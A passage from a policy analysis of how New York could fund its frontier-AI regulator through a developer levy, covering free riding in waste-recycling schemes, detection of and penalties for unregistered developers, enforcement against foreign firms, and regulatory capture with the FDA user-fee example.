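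A regulator that could hold back a model, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders might, would give developers a much stronger reason to avoid registering than the fee does. If such an order delayed a product that brought in a tenth of R's revenue, R would lose about $115 million in sales each week. Funding the regulator from taxes would save R the $1.69 million fee but leave that risk unchanged, so it would do little to persuade a reluctant developer to register.

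### Evidence from packaging and electrical waste

The best measurements of this kind of free riding come from extended producer responsibility schemes, which make companies pay for the waste their products become. Companies have to identify themselves, register and contribute, much as AI developers do in New York. In the Council of the EU's *On-line marketplaces* (2024), the governments of Czechia, Denmark, France and Slovakia complained that the cost of free riding fell on EU producers, municipalities and citizens. They estimated that Czechia alone lost tens of millions of euros in fees a year, but did not explain how they calculated this.

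The National Audit Office used the regulator's files to estimate how many companies had failed to register. Between 2009 and 2016, officials followed up 1,779 suspected free riders in England and found that 311, or 17.5 per cent, had broken the rules. Another 1,889 suspects had no recorded follow-up. If the same proportion had broken the rules, 331 more companies should have been paying, which implied that at least 4.5 per cent of obligated companies had not registered. The regulator thought the unregistered companies were small, but Costcutter had not been, and the auditors found no analysis to support the regulator's view.

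The Slovak Environment Agency's *Study on Estimation of Free-Riding Share* (2024) compared two registers and found about 255,000 active businesses in relevant industries that were missing from the packaging register. The researchers kept those in industries where at least 3 per cent of businesses had registered and added others with revenue of €1 million or more, which left about 65,500 potential producers. They then estimated how much packaging these firms sold from the average tonnage of registered firms in each industry, adjusted downward. Two versions of the calculation put free riders' share of plastic packaging at 12.2 and 14.2 per cent. The result depends heavily on the adjustment and on how closely the missing firms resemble the registered ones.

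For electrical goods, Hilton and colleagues assumed that 30 per cent of sales take place online and that unregistered sellers make 10 to 30 per cent of those, or 3 to 9 per cent of all sales. They called their overall range of 5 to 10 per cent "speculative". They also cited a UK estimate of 7 per cent for 2015 and a survey in which 11 recycling schemes put non-compliance at around 13 per cent. Material Focus' *Electrical waste challenges and opportunities* added only 3 per cent to the reported weight of goods sold in the UK in 2017, a correction that covers free riders, reporting errors, changes in product weight and exports together.

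| Scheme | Estimated free riding | Measured by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK packaging, 2009–16 | At least 4.5% | Number of companies | National Audit Office |
| Slovak plastic packaging, 2022 | 12–14% | Weight | Slovak Environment Agency |
| Electrical goods, OECD countries | 3–9% | Sales | Hilton and colleagues |
| UK electrical goods, 2015 | 7% | Weight | Study cited by Hilton and colleagues |
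| UK electrical goods, 2017 | 3%, including other corrections | Weight | Material Focus |

Non-compliance is far higher than average for some products. Recolight, which runs a UK recycling scheme for lighting, expects complete data to show that online marketplaces account for more than 25 per cent of sales of consumer light fittings and 35 per cent of lamps, according to Envirotec's *Online marketplaces reveal the scale of WEEE non-compliance in UK lighting* (2026). Recolight treats these shares as a measure of past non-compliance. It is not a neutral source, because it has campaigned for years to make online sellers pay.

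Businesses missing from a register are often late rather than evading it. Shortly before a year-end deadline, more than 70 per cent of large producers in Germany had yet to confirm their packaging volumes, according to *Companies risking distribution ban*, a press release from ZSVR, the country's packaging register. In England, 1,183 businesses failed to renew their registration in 2025. The Environment Agency's *Compliance monitoring and enforcement activity 2025* (2026) reports that all but 14 of them then registered or proved to be exempt, and that those 14 had accounted for only 59 tonnes of packaging the year before. An incomplete list of AI developers in January 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of evasion.

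The free-riding percentages from these schemes don't carry over to AI. In a scheme with thousands of companies, free riding of 5 per cent raises everyone else's bill by about 5 per cent. With eight AI developers, even one free rider would be an eighth of the group. The leading developers are also well known, employ many lawyers and have offices the state can find, while the typical free rider in these schemes is a small or distant seller. Hilton and colleagues found that many of those sellers didn't know the rules.

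The reasons for free riding carry over better. Complicated corporate groups can overlook a subsidiary, as Costcutter did. Foreign sellers are hard to pursue even when officials know who they are. Flemish officials wrote to 51 companies about electrical waste, and six months later seven had complied, six had left the market and 38 were still breaking the rules. In New York, the companies most likely not to register are therefore foreign laboratories with no American office and diversified groups that don't think of themselves as AI developers.

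### Voluntary funds for AI safety

Developers have already put some money into a common fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. That October, they and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research. The amount gives some idea of what companies will contribute voluntarily, although the fund was not meant to pay for a regulator. It was about the same as the reported budget of New York's office, and part of it came from the philanthropists.

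*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay outside assessors so that no assessor depended on the company it was judging. Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is many times what a New York levy is likely to cost them.

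Capital spending is an awkward base for the contribution because a developer that builds its own data centres has a lot of it, while one that rents the same chips from a cloud provider records most of the cost as an operating expense. Counting all AI spending, as the FRONTIER Act does, would avoid this problem.

The bigger weakness of Koivula and Tlaie's plan is that a developer could refuse to join and still benefit from the public trust the assessments created. They compare the plan to the German inspection associations known as TÜV, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Members had a selective incentive to join, because they got inspection and insurance for their own boilers. American nuclear operators set up a similar body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the industry's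 mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover.

An AI fund could copy this by assessing only contributors' models. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments. But a developer that expected a bad result would have the most reason to stay out, and its model would go untested. A voluntary fund could pay for useful work on willing companies' models, but a regulator that has to supervise every large developer needs a levy or taxes.

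### Governments that rely on another country's tests

UK taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, which tests models developed by American companies. A September 2026 column in Mint calls the institute the world's best-funded agency of its kind and notes that it had early access to Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic initially restricted because of its cyber capabilities. The UK spends roughly $1.30 per person a year on the institute, while the United States spends about three cents on CAISI.

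CAISI also publishes evaluations that others can use, such as its study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the United States is not simply free riding on Britain. The UK gets benefits from its institute that it doesn't have to share, including officials who understand the technology and early warning of threats to its own networks. It is like Olson's large member, which gains enough to keep paying regardless of what others contribute. But because the UK pays for the sake of these private gains, it could cut the budget if they shrank, regardless of the harm to other countries.

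Governments that rely on the institute also depend on developers' cooperation, because developers give it access voluntarily and it can't enforce anything. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so a foreign government may never learn what they found. A government without its own testers also can't choose what gets tested, such as whether a model's safeguards work as well in Portuguese as in English.

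*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called on 22 September for mandatory testing before release. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and asked UN members to consider a new international body. Some signatories, including Canada and Singapore, have their own AI safety institutes. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

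Stanciuc's list of demands does not include a way to share the cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency charges its members on a scale based largely on national income, and an AI body could do the same. The effect of a country's exit would then follow the formula for a levy on revenue. The United States and China produce a little over two-fifths of the world's output, so without them every other country's contribution would rise by roughly three-quarters.

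The UK could instead charge developers for each test. But while access is voluntary, a developer could avoid the fee by refusing the test. Parliament would have to make testing compulsory before the institute could rely on fees for income.

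## Finding firms that have not registered and charging them

New York's list of registered developers will include only firms that have come forward, so the office needs other evidence to find the rest. With perhaps five to twelve firms obligated to register, it can investigate each suspected firm individually, which a packaging regulator with thousands of companies cannot do. It is harder to prove that a firm is over the thresholds or to collect money from one that has no assets in the United States.

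### Building a list of candidates

Most developers advertise their models because they need customers, so an official can find them by reading launch announcements and searching app stores, cloud platforms' catalogues and public repositories such as Hugging Face. California's law has the same thresholds as New York's, so a firm that has published a safety framework under it but has not registered in New York is an obvious firm to investigate.

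The office can then estimate how much computation the firm used. Suppose a foreign laboratory's technical report describes a model that uses 300 billion parameters for each token and trained on 60 trillion tokens. The standard approximation puts its training at 1.08 × 10^26 operations, just over New York's threshold. If that estimate could be wrong by 30 per cent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so the office would have grounds to write to the firm but not to bill it. A model with an estimate of 5 × 10^26 would be over the threshold even if the estimate were three times too high. Many developers of closed models publish neither parameter nor token counts, so the office would have to rely on reports of how many chips they use, or on outside estimates such as Epoch AI's.

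Financial accounts help rule firms out. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a company that has spent $30 million on computing is almost certainly below the threshold. Cloud providers could confirm the size of a particular run, but they have no standing duty to report it to New York.

Employees often know whether a training run passed the threshold. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became the final RAISE Act, contains no whistleblower protections, unlike California's law. However, New York's Labor Law generally bars employers from punishing workers who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a public body. Infobae notes that the public can already report suspected safety incidents to the office. The office could take tips about unregistered developers in the same way.

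Competitors also have a reason to report a missing firm, since its absence can add $1 million to each of their bills. A public list of payers helps them notice who is missing. Ofcom decided to publish one for its online-safety fees, according to MLex's *UK finalizes online safety fees regime, confirms public list of paying platforms* (2026), and it did so when it sent its first invoices. Ofcom also makes it harder to drop out quietly by requiring a provider whose revenue falls below the threshold to say so at least six months before the charging year starts. The RAISE Act requires no such notice, so if a developer stops filing, the office will have to find out whether it has left the state or is ignoring the law.

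### From a first letter to a court order

New York requires notice and a hearing before the office imposes penalties under section 1428, but the state has not published a full procedure. The table sets out a procedure the office could follow, with a higher standard of proof for more serious consequences. Some steps would need a new rule, and a few might need an amendment to the Act.

| Step | What the office should have to show | What the firm can do |
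|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reasonable grounds to think the firm must register | Register, or explain why the law does not cover it |
| Demand for information | The records bear on computation, revenue or links with New York | Ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand |
| Decision on status | The firm more likely than not meets every test | Have a hearing, then go to court |
| Estimated bill | A reasonable estimate from the best figures available | Replace the estimate by filing real figures |
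| Back-charge with interest | The firm's status and share in each past year | Dispute any year separately |
| Penalty | A failure to file or pay, and fair warning | Have a hearing, then go to court |
| Collection | A final decision or court judgment | Prove payment, or ask for time to pay |
| Restriction on sales | A continuing breach that milder measures have not ended | Argue its case before a judge, or comply |

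The office needs little proof to send the first letter, because the letter puts almost no burden on the firm. For comparison, the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue a provisional notice when it has "reasonable grounds for believing" that a provider has broken a rule. The letter should name the model that brought the firm to the office's attention, give the estimate of that model's computation and set a deadline. Many cases may end at this stage, as most did when English packaging officials followed up lapsed registrations in 2025.

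If a firm doesn't answer, the office needs another way to get the facts. The RAISE Act lets it ask for any information it requires in a disclosure statement, but that is little use if the firm refuses to file one. New York's administrative procedure law provides for subpoenas in hearings, and the Attorney General can use subpoenas to investigate persistent illegality in business. The administrative procedure law also normally makes the agency prove its case, and a reviewing court asks whether substantial evidence supports the decision. The legislature could make the case easier to prove by presuming that a firm is over the threshold if a published estimate puts its model there, unless the firm produces its training records. This would be a reasonable burden because the firm has those records and the office doesn't.

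New York's sales tax offers a model for estimated bills. When a business files no return, the state's tax department can calculate what it owes from whatever information is available, including its stock, purchases and rent. The business then has 90 days to ask for a hearing. The AI office could estimate the revenue of a developer that files nothing from news reports and investors' statements, and replace the estimate if the developer filed audited figures. An equal-shares levy would simplify this step, because the office would only have to establish that the firm belonged in the group.

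### Charging for past years

A back-charge should equal what the firm would have paid if it had registered on time, plus interest. Suppose five developers should have split a $20 million bill equally in 2027 and again in 2028, but one of them, R, never registered. The other four each paid $5 million a year instead of $4 million. The office finds R in the middle of 2029 and bills it $8 million for the two missing shares. At 9 per cent simple interest, New York's usual rate on court judgments, counted from the end of each year, R owes another $720,000. If the office returned the money to the other four, each would get $2.18 million: its $2 million overpayment plus $180,000 in interest.

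UK law is clearer than New York's about whether a regulator can do this. If Ofcom thinks a provider has not paid its full online-safety fee for the current year or an earlier one, the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets it send a notice stating the amount and a deadline. The same law, in *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, allows a lump-sum penalty, a daily one or both, with separate lump sums for different years. Ofcom can also sue for the debt, but only after sending the notice. For charges owed by telecoms companies, *Penalties for non-payment of charges* allows a penalty only after the company's time to object has run out.

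In New York, R could argue that it owed nothing for 2027 because the department never assessed it. The department has a good reply, because the Act requires it to assess "large frontier developers", not only those that have filed. A late assessment would therefore correct an omission rather than create a new liability. But the other four firms would already have paid all the department's 2027 expenses, and the Act doesn't let it recover more than that. If it kept R's $8 million, it would have collected $24 million a year for two years in which its work cost $20 million a year. The safest course would be to credit the money to the firms that had overpaid.

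The RAISE Act doesn't mention interest or limit how far back the department can charge firms. New York generally allows three years for lawsuits over liabilities that a statute creates, but that limit may not apply to the office's own hearings. The office should settle both points in a rule before the first firm is late.

### The deterrence test

A developer thinking only about money would compare the cost of registering with the likely cost of hiding. Let A be its share of the levy for one year and F the penalty it would pay on top of A if the office caught it. If p is the chance of being caught, hiding costs p(A + F) on average. Leaving aside the cost of other duties, registering is cheaper, or at least no dearer, when

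p ≥ A / (A + F)

New York's penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year. For a developer with a $4 million share, registering is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is at least 92 per cent. The table gives this minimum chance for several shares, and adds the two other amounts the state might be able to claim. T's $28,000 and P's $11.25 million are the smallest and largest shares when the five firms split $20 million according to group revenue.

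| Share for one year | Daily penalty only | Daily penalty and $1m civil penalty | Daily penalty and a second amount equal to the share | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $28,000 | 7% | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| $1.3m | 78% | 49% | 44% | 33% |
| $4m | 92% | 75% | 48% | 43% |
| $11.25m | 97% | 89% | 49% | 47% |

Fixed penalties deter firms that owe a small share much better than firms that owe a large one. A penalty equal to the unpaid share works about equally well for any firm, because on its own it lowers the chance of being caught needed to deter non-payment to 50 per cent, whatever the share. A penalty of three times the share would lower it to 25 per cent.

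Being able to charge for past years matters more than the size of the fine. If a caught developer owed only the penalty and not the missing share, registering would be cheaper only when the chance of being caught times the penalty (pF) was at least the share (A). With a $4 million share and a $1.365 million penalty, registering would never be cheaper, even if the office caught every evader. Back-charges also make it riskier to hide for longer. If the office had a 40 per cent chance of finding a firm each year, it would have a 78 per cent chance of finding it within three years.

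The office would almost certainly notice a developer like OpenAI, so p is practically 100 per cent and even a small penalty is enough to deter it. The test is more useful for a foreign laboratory or a little-known subsidiary. For a foreign firm, p should be the chance that the office both finds the firm and collects the money. If the office has a 90 per cent chance of finding the firm and a 30 per cent chance of then collecting, p is only 27 per cent, too low for any of the penalties in the table to deter a firm with a $4 million share.

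### Which penalties New York can use

The daily penalty might come to much less than $365,000. The Act counts each day the firm "fails to file", which suggests that the count starts when the duty to file does. But a firm could argue that the count should start only when the office gives notice, because the office cannot impose the penalty without it. If a court agreed and the firm registered 30 days after the notice, the penalty would be $30,000, and the chance of detection needed for a $4 million share would rise to 99 per cent.

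The civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation probably applies to a large developer that fails to file a disclosure statement. The Attorney General can seek the penalty when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document, and the law firm Wiley's summary of the Act includes the disclosure statement among those documents. A developer could argue that only section 1428 applies, because firms "file" a disclosure statement and that section has its own penalty for failing to do so. That argument looks weak, because section 1428 adds its penalties to any others in the Act. National Law Review also treats the two provisions as distinct. A court might still award less than $1 million, particularly against a firm that had made an honest mistake.

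Lawyers could also dispute whether the "amount equal to the assessments owed" is a penalty or just the debt. If it is just the debt, the last two columns of the table do not apply. The ban covers work done "in whole or in part" in New York, while the penalty clause uses only the words "in part". A court is unlikely to exempt a firm that did all its work in the state, but the legislature could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

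New York's False Claims Act might impose a bigger penalty than the RAISE Act does. It covers people who knowingly avoid an obligation to pay money to the state, even if the amount hasn't been fixed, and it generally triples the damages. A developer that avoided a $4 million share by not registering could owe $12 million, so registering would be cheaper if the chance of being caught was more than a third. Whistleblowers who bring successful cases normally receive between 15 and 30 per cent of what the state recovers, so an engineer who reported the firm could earn more than $1 million. Nobody appears to have tested the False Claims Act on an unpaid regulatory levy. The developer would point out that the RAISE Act creates no private right of action, though the Attorney General could bring the case.

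### Why the ban may matter more than the fines

Section 1428 also prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without filing and paying. The state's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves remedies under other laws. The Attorney General would have a strong case against a developer that kept selling its model after a warning.

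The firm would then risk losing far more than the levy. If 1 per cent of R's $60 billion in revenue comes from New York and it keeps 30 cents of each dollar, a month without sales there would cost it $15 million. Adding that to the daily penalty lowers the chance of detection needed to deter R from evading a $4 million share from 92 to 21 per cent. Ordering the firm to register and pay within 30 days would be more proportionate than cutting off a model that hospitals and banks were using, which a judge would probably not do first. A firm that disobeyed the order would be in contempt of court. The developer might also object that stopping it from distributing a model restricts speech.

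The ban can lose an unregistered developer customers even without a court order. Large customers often require suppliers to promise that they comply with the law, and they can check New York's public list before signing. UK financial law goes further, because a firm that does regulated business without authorisation generally cannot enforce the resulting agreements against its customers. New York could adopt a milder version by forbidding state agencies to buy from unregistered developers.

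The Paypers reported that the state has declined to explain how it would act against unregistered firms. The office would deter evasion better by publishing the steps it intends to take, since a developer can't weigh a risk it knows nothing about.

### How the UK pursues unpaid data protection fees

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, collects an annual fee from more than a million organisations that handle personal data. When the current system began in 2018, most small organisations owed £40 and the largest owed £2,900. The standard penalties for not paying were £400 and £4,000. If an organisation that was caught had to pay the fee as well as the penalty, the deterrence test would require a 9 per cent chance of detection for small organisations and 42 per cent for the largest.

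The ICO sends a notice that it intends to impose a penalty, and the organisation can pay or give its reasons for not paying. Between September and November 2018 it sent more than 900 of these notices, and it issued more than 100 penalties in the first round. Organisations can appeal to a tribunal. The paint company Farrow & Ball appealed against a £4,000 penalty, blaming an internal mistake, but the tribunal dismissed the appeal because a reasonable company would have had systems for paying on time.

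In late 2019 the ICO began writing to every company on the UK's register to remind them of the fee. That works because almost any company might handle personal data. For AI, a mass mailing would reach hundreds of thousands of companies that had never trained a model, so the office would do better to send twenty or thirty carefully researched letters.

Collecting a penalty can take much longer than issuing one. If directors use insolvency to avoid a fine, the ICO can nominate a specialist to investigate the company, which sometimes leads to personal claims against the directors. The ICO says this process can take several years. It has listed four court orders winding up companies at its request so far in 2026–27. These cases concern its fines in general, including those for nuisance calls, rather than the fee. New York could have similar trouble collecting if a group trained its model through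 a subsidiary with no money of its own, because the Act counts affiliates' revenue but does not expressly make affiliates liable for the developer's share.

### Firms with no assets in the country

Ofcom's experience with online services shows how hard it can be to make foreign companies pay. Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies, many based entirely abroad, according to its *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). If a company has British assets, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise it has to trace people and property in another country and hope that the courts there will recognise a UK judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places that require them to disclose very little.

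Between April 2025 and June 2026, Ofcom fined nine companies that were based overseas or did not say where they were based, for a total of £6.1 million before daily penalties. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) gives those figures but not how much the companies paid, because the law restricts what Ofcom can disclose about individual businesses. City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*, written when the total was nearly £3 million, reported that much of the money was unpaid.

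Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026) show that it received £1.1 million in online-safety penalties in the year to March 2026. That figure covers a shorter period than the £6.1 million and includes British firms, so dividing one by the other would not give a recovery rate. Across all industries, Ofcom issued £47.2 million in penalties that year and collected £47.1 million, nearly all of it from postal and telecoms companies. Those companies have assets in Britain and want to stay in business there.

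The American message board 4chan has refused to pay anything. Ofcom fined it £450,000 for not checking users' ages, plus £500 a day if it did not fix the problem, and other penalties took the total to £520,000, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. 4chan's lawyer said it operates only in the United States and breaks no law there, SCL's *Ofcom fines 4chan £450,000 for not protecting children* reports. American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines and taxes, so Ofcom has little chance of collecting the money through American courts.

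New York is in a stronger position against developers elsewhere in the United States. In *Milwaukee County v. M.E. White Co.* (1935), the Supreme Court held that a state's courts must honour another state's tax judgment. New York could therefore get a judgment for an unpaid share and enforce it in California or Texas. The rule is less certain for penalties, which is another reason to make the back-charge most of what an unregistered firm owes.

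A laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris with no American assets is as far out of New York's reach as 4chan is out of Ofcom's. But if the laboratory sells its model through a US cloud platform, New York could claim the platform's next payment to it, because a creditor with a court judgment can ask for money that a third party owes the debtor. If the laboratory released its weights openly and earned nothing from them in the United States, New York would have no payment to claim.

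The remaining option is to restrict access. With a court's approval, Ofcom can have payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service, or have internet providers block it in the UK. It can't do this over an unpaid fine alone; the company must still be breaking its safety duties. New York's ban is written more broadly, because failing to pay the levy is itself a breach, but the RAISE Act gives the office no power over payment companies, app stores or internet providers.

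In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it used people's data, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. New York could not be sure of the same cooperation from app stores without a court order, and copies of DeepSeek's open models would stay available in any case.

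The EU's AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the European market, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission can then fine the provider or order it to withdraw the model. The representative gives officials someone to contact, but the Act does not make it pay the provider's fines. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter, since a platform's legal representative can itself be liable for breaches.

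New York asks for three contacts but does not require any of them to be in the United States. It could require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to accept legal papers, and to provide a bond covering one year's share. If an insurer charged 2 per cent for a $4 million bond, the developer would pay $80,000 a year. If the developer stopped paying its share, the state could claim on the bond instead of pursuing the firm abroad. But a firm that had never registered would not have provided a bond, so this would help only with firms that registered and later stopped paying.

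### Who covers the missing share

While the office looks for R, it needs another source for R's $4 million. The other four developers could pay it immediately, the office could draw on a reserve, or the state could advance the money.

| Method | Each of the other four pays for the year | If R pays later | If R never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the other bills | $5m | Each gets $1m back | Each loses $1m |
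| Use a $4m reserve | $4m, having already paid $1m into the reserve | The office refills the reserve | Each pays another $1m to refill it |
| State advances the money | $4m | The state gets $4m back | Taxpayers lose $4m |

Raising registered firms' bills is the simplest method and the closest to the current Act, which lets the department recover its expenses from large developers but has no provision for those that have not registered. Bills are also likely to rise suddenly under this method, because the group has only five firms.

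A reserve mainly changes when the firms pay. If the four built it up over four years, each would pay an extra $250,000 a year instead of $1 million at once. This would make their bills steadier, but it wouldn't help in the first year, when the office is most likely to have missed a firm. The department would also have to argue that money it had not yet spent was an "operating expense".

The UK used public money at first and plans to recover it. Before its online-safety fees began, Ofcom kept some of the money it collected from radio spectrum users, which would otherwise have gone to the government. In 2025–26 it spent £88.7 million of this on online safety and the regulation of video-sharing platforms, up from £78 million the year before. *Recovery of OFCOM's initial costs*, part of the Online Safety Act, requires Ofcom to charge providers additional fees to recover the spectrum money it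 spent on online safety before the first charging year. New York could similarly cover missing shares from its budget and recover the money later through back-charges.

After that, Ofcom carries any shortfall into the following year's fees, so the firms that pay eventually cover those that don't. In its accounts for the much smaller video-on-demand levy, Ofcom separates fees received from unpaid fees it still expects to collect. For 2025–26, it received £75,448 and had nothing outstanding. The distinction would be useful in New York, because the office need not bill other firms for a debt it expects to collect next year.

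Refunds work with any of these methods, but only if the office finds the missing firm and collects what it owes. Each firm that covered the missing share should get back the amount it overpaid. If R's $4 million went toward reducing the next year's bill instead, part of it would go back to R as a payer, and part would benefit any new developer that had not helped cover R's share.

A sensible combination for New York would have the state advance a missing share for up to three years while the office pursues the firm. If the office collected the money, it would repay the state. If it failed, taxpayers would cover the loss up to a fixed limit and the registered developers would share the rest. With a limit of $2 million, taxpayers would cover half of R's share and the four developers would cover the other half, at $500,000 each. The legislature would have to approve this arrangement.

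### Paying to pursue other firms

The office also has to pay for the search. In UK financial services, licensed firms pay for the pursuit of unlicensed ones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, brokers and other financial companies, is funded by the firms it authorises rather than by general taxation. It publishes more than 2,000 warnings a year about unauthorised firms and individuals and prosecutes some of them. The FCA keeps enough of the fines it collects to cover certain enforcement costs, which reduces law-abiding firms' fees, and passes the rest to the Treasury.

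The UK's Gambling Commission also uses licence fees to act against illegal operators, but the government has started to share the cost. In its November 2025 budget it promised the Commission £26 million over three years to fight the illegal market. The same budget raised the tax on online gaming, and licensed companies had warned that higher taxes would drive customers to illegal sites.

Licensed firms can fairly object that they follow the rules yet have to pay for policing those who don't, and that their fees rise as the lawbreaking gets worse. The usual reply is that they benefit directly from enforcement. A licensed bookmaker may win back customers when an illegal site closes, and an honest investment firm suffers when fraudsters make people distrust the whole industry.

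That reply is weaker for AI developers. The levy is such a small part of their costs that a rival gains almost no commercial advantage by evading it, and closing an unregistered laboratory might not bring the others many customers. Registered developers do benefit when the office finds another payer, but only if finding the firm costs less than it owes. The other four would gain if the office spent $300,000 to find R and recovered $8 million, but they would lose if it spent $1.5 million on a foreign laboratory that owed $1.3 million and had no American assets.

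The public might still want the office to pursue that laboratory, because an unregistered developer may also be ignoring its safety duties. The public would then benefit most, so taxpayers should bear most of the cost. Registered developers could reasonably pay, up to a yearly limit, for routine checks of releases and for letters to firms that probably need to register. The legislature could fund long investigations and foreign lawsuits separately.

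## Keeping the regulator independent of the firms that fund it

A developer that pays for its regulator also cares how strictly the regulator treats it. Regulatory capture is when a regulator serves the firms it supervises instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is the usual outcome, because each firm has far more at stake in a regulator's decisions than each citizen does. His argument applies to tax-funded regulators too, but a levy may give firms more ways to influence the regulator.

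### How payment can become influence

A firm that contributes voluntarily can threaten to stop, whereas a developer that withholds its share of a compulsory levy owes a debt and is breaking the law. Full cost recovery adds some protection, because the regulator can spread a departing firm's share among the remaining firms.

Developers that pay a levy can still lobby to cut the regulator's budget. If five developers split a $20 million bill equally and the legislature cut the budget by a quarter, each would save $1 million a year. That is trivial for most of them, but a smaller office would also ask them fewer questions. Developers can lobby against a tax-funded budget too, but a levy lets them present a request for cuts as a complaint about costs.

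Withdrawing from New York would cost most developers far more than the levy, but a developer could still threaten to move its engineers or cancel a data centre. The governor might then worry more about jobs than about the fee. If only a few developers pay the levy, the others might side with that developer because its departure would raise their bills.

Firms may also want faster decisions in return for their fees. This matters most when a regulator has to approve a product before it goes on sale, which New York's office does not do.

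A regulator can also depend on developers for staff and tests. Few people outside these companies understand frontier models well, and an official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid upsetting it. A developer can give a regulator computing power or early access to a model and later withdraw either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access inside their companies. Disputes over what these evaluators may publish have already begun. A levy can pay for better salaries and independent tests, but only a legal right of access stops a developer from withdrawing its cooperation.

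### Drug-review fees in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has charged for reviewing them since 1992, after companies and patients complained that reviews took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act gave the agency money for more reviewers, and the agency committed to performance goals, as FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* explains. Its main goals are to finish 90 per cent of standard reviews within ten months and 90 per cent of priority reviews within six, with the clock for new drugs starting after an initial filing period. In fiscal year 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, whether or not the FDA approved the drug.

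Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current ones run until September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA holds public meetings, negotiates a draft letter of commitments with the industry and invites public comment, according to American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. Minutes of a November 2025 meeting about the programme's finances (FDA, 2025) list ten officials and seven industry representatives, including people from Eli Lilly and Bayer.

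FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, a slide presentation, describes the reauthorization talks as covering improvements to the review process, with "no discussion of policy". That distinction is hard to maintain, because how quickly officials must review a drug and what work the fees will pay for are policy choices. For example, until 2002 the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

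Fees now provide roughly 70 per cent of the FDA's money for drug review, according to *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) from ITIF, a think tank that supports the fee programme. The FDA would therefore struggle if Congress let the fees lapse. Congress renewed them on 30 September 2022, the last possible day, and the FDA had to draw on its reserves and ask companies to pay quickly, as Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea* reported.

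Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Approval times had been falling before 1992, but Ernst Berndt and colleagues accounted for that trend in a 2005 study and still credited the fee law with a large part of the improvement.

Studies disagree about whether drugs became less safe after the fee law. The audit office found that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 3.1 per cent of drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 per cent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Berndt's group found no statistically significant change in withdrawals. Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) followed drugs for up to 16 years and also counted those that later received the FDA's strongest warning. They found 26.7 warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved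 after the law, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the fees, because the kinds of drugs and the FDA's willingness to issue warnings also changed.

In a 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drug approvals bunched in the two months before the FDA's review deadlines. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those months as for others, but there were so few withdrawals that the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data and said they could not reproduce the result. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a longer study in 2012.

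Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) examined 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline later had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. But treatments reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, perhaps because their evidence was clearer. Rushing a difficult review to meet a deadline may therefore be more dangerous than reviewing quickly.

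Faster reviews also help patients who need a new drug. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access had saved up to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had taken at most 56,000. The estimated benefit depends on economic assumptions about what patients gain from new drugs.

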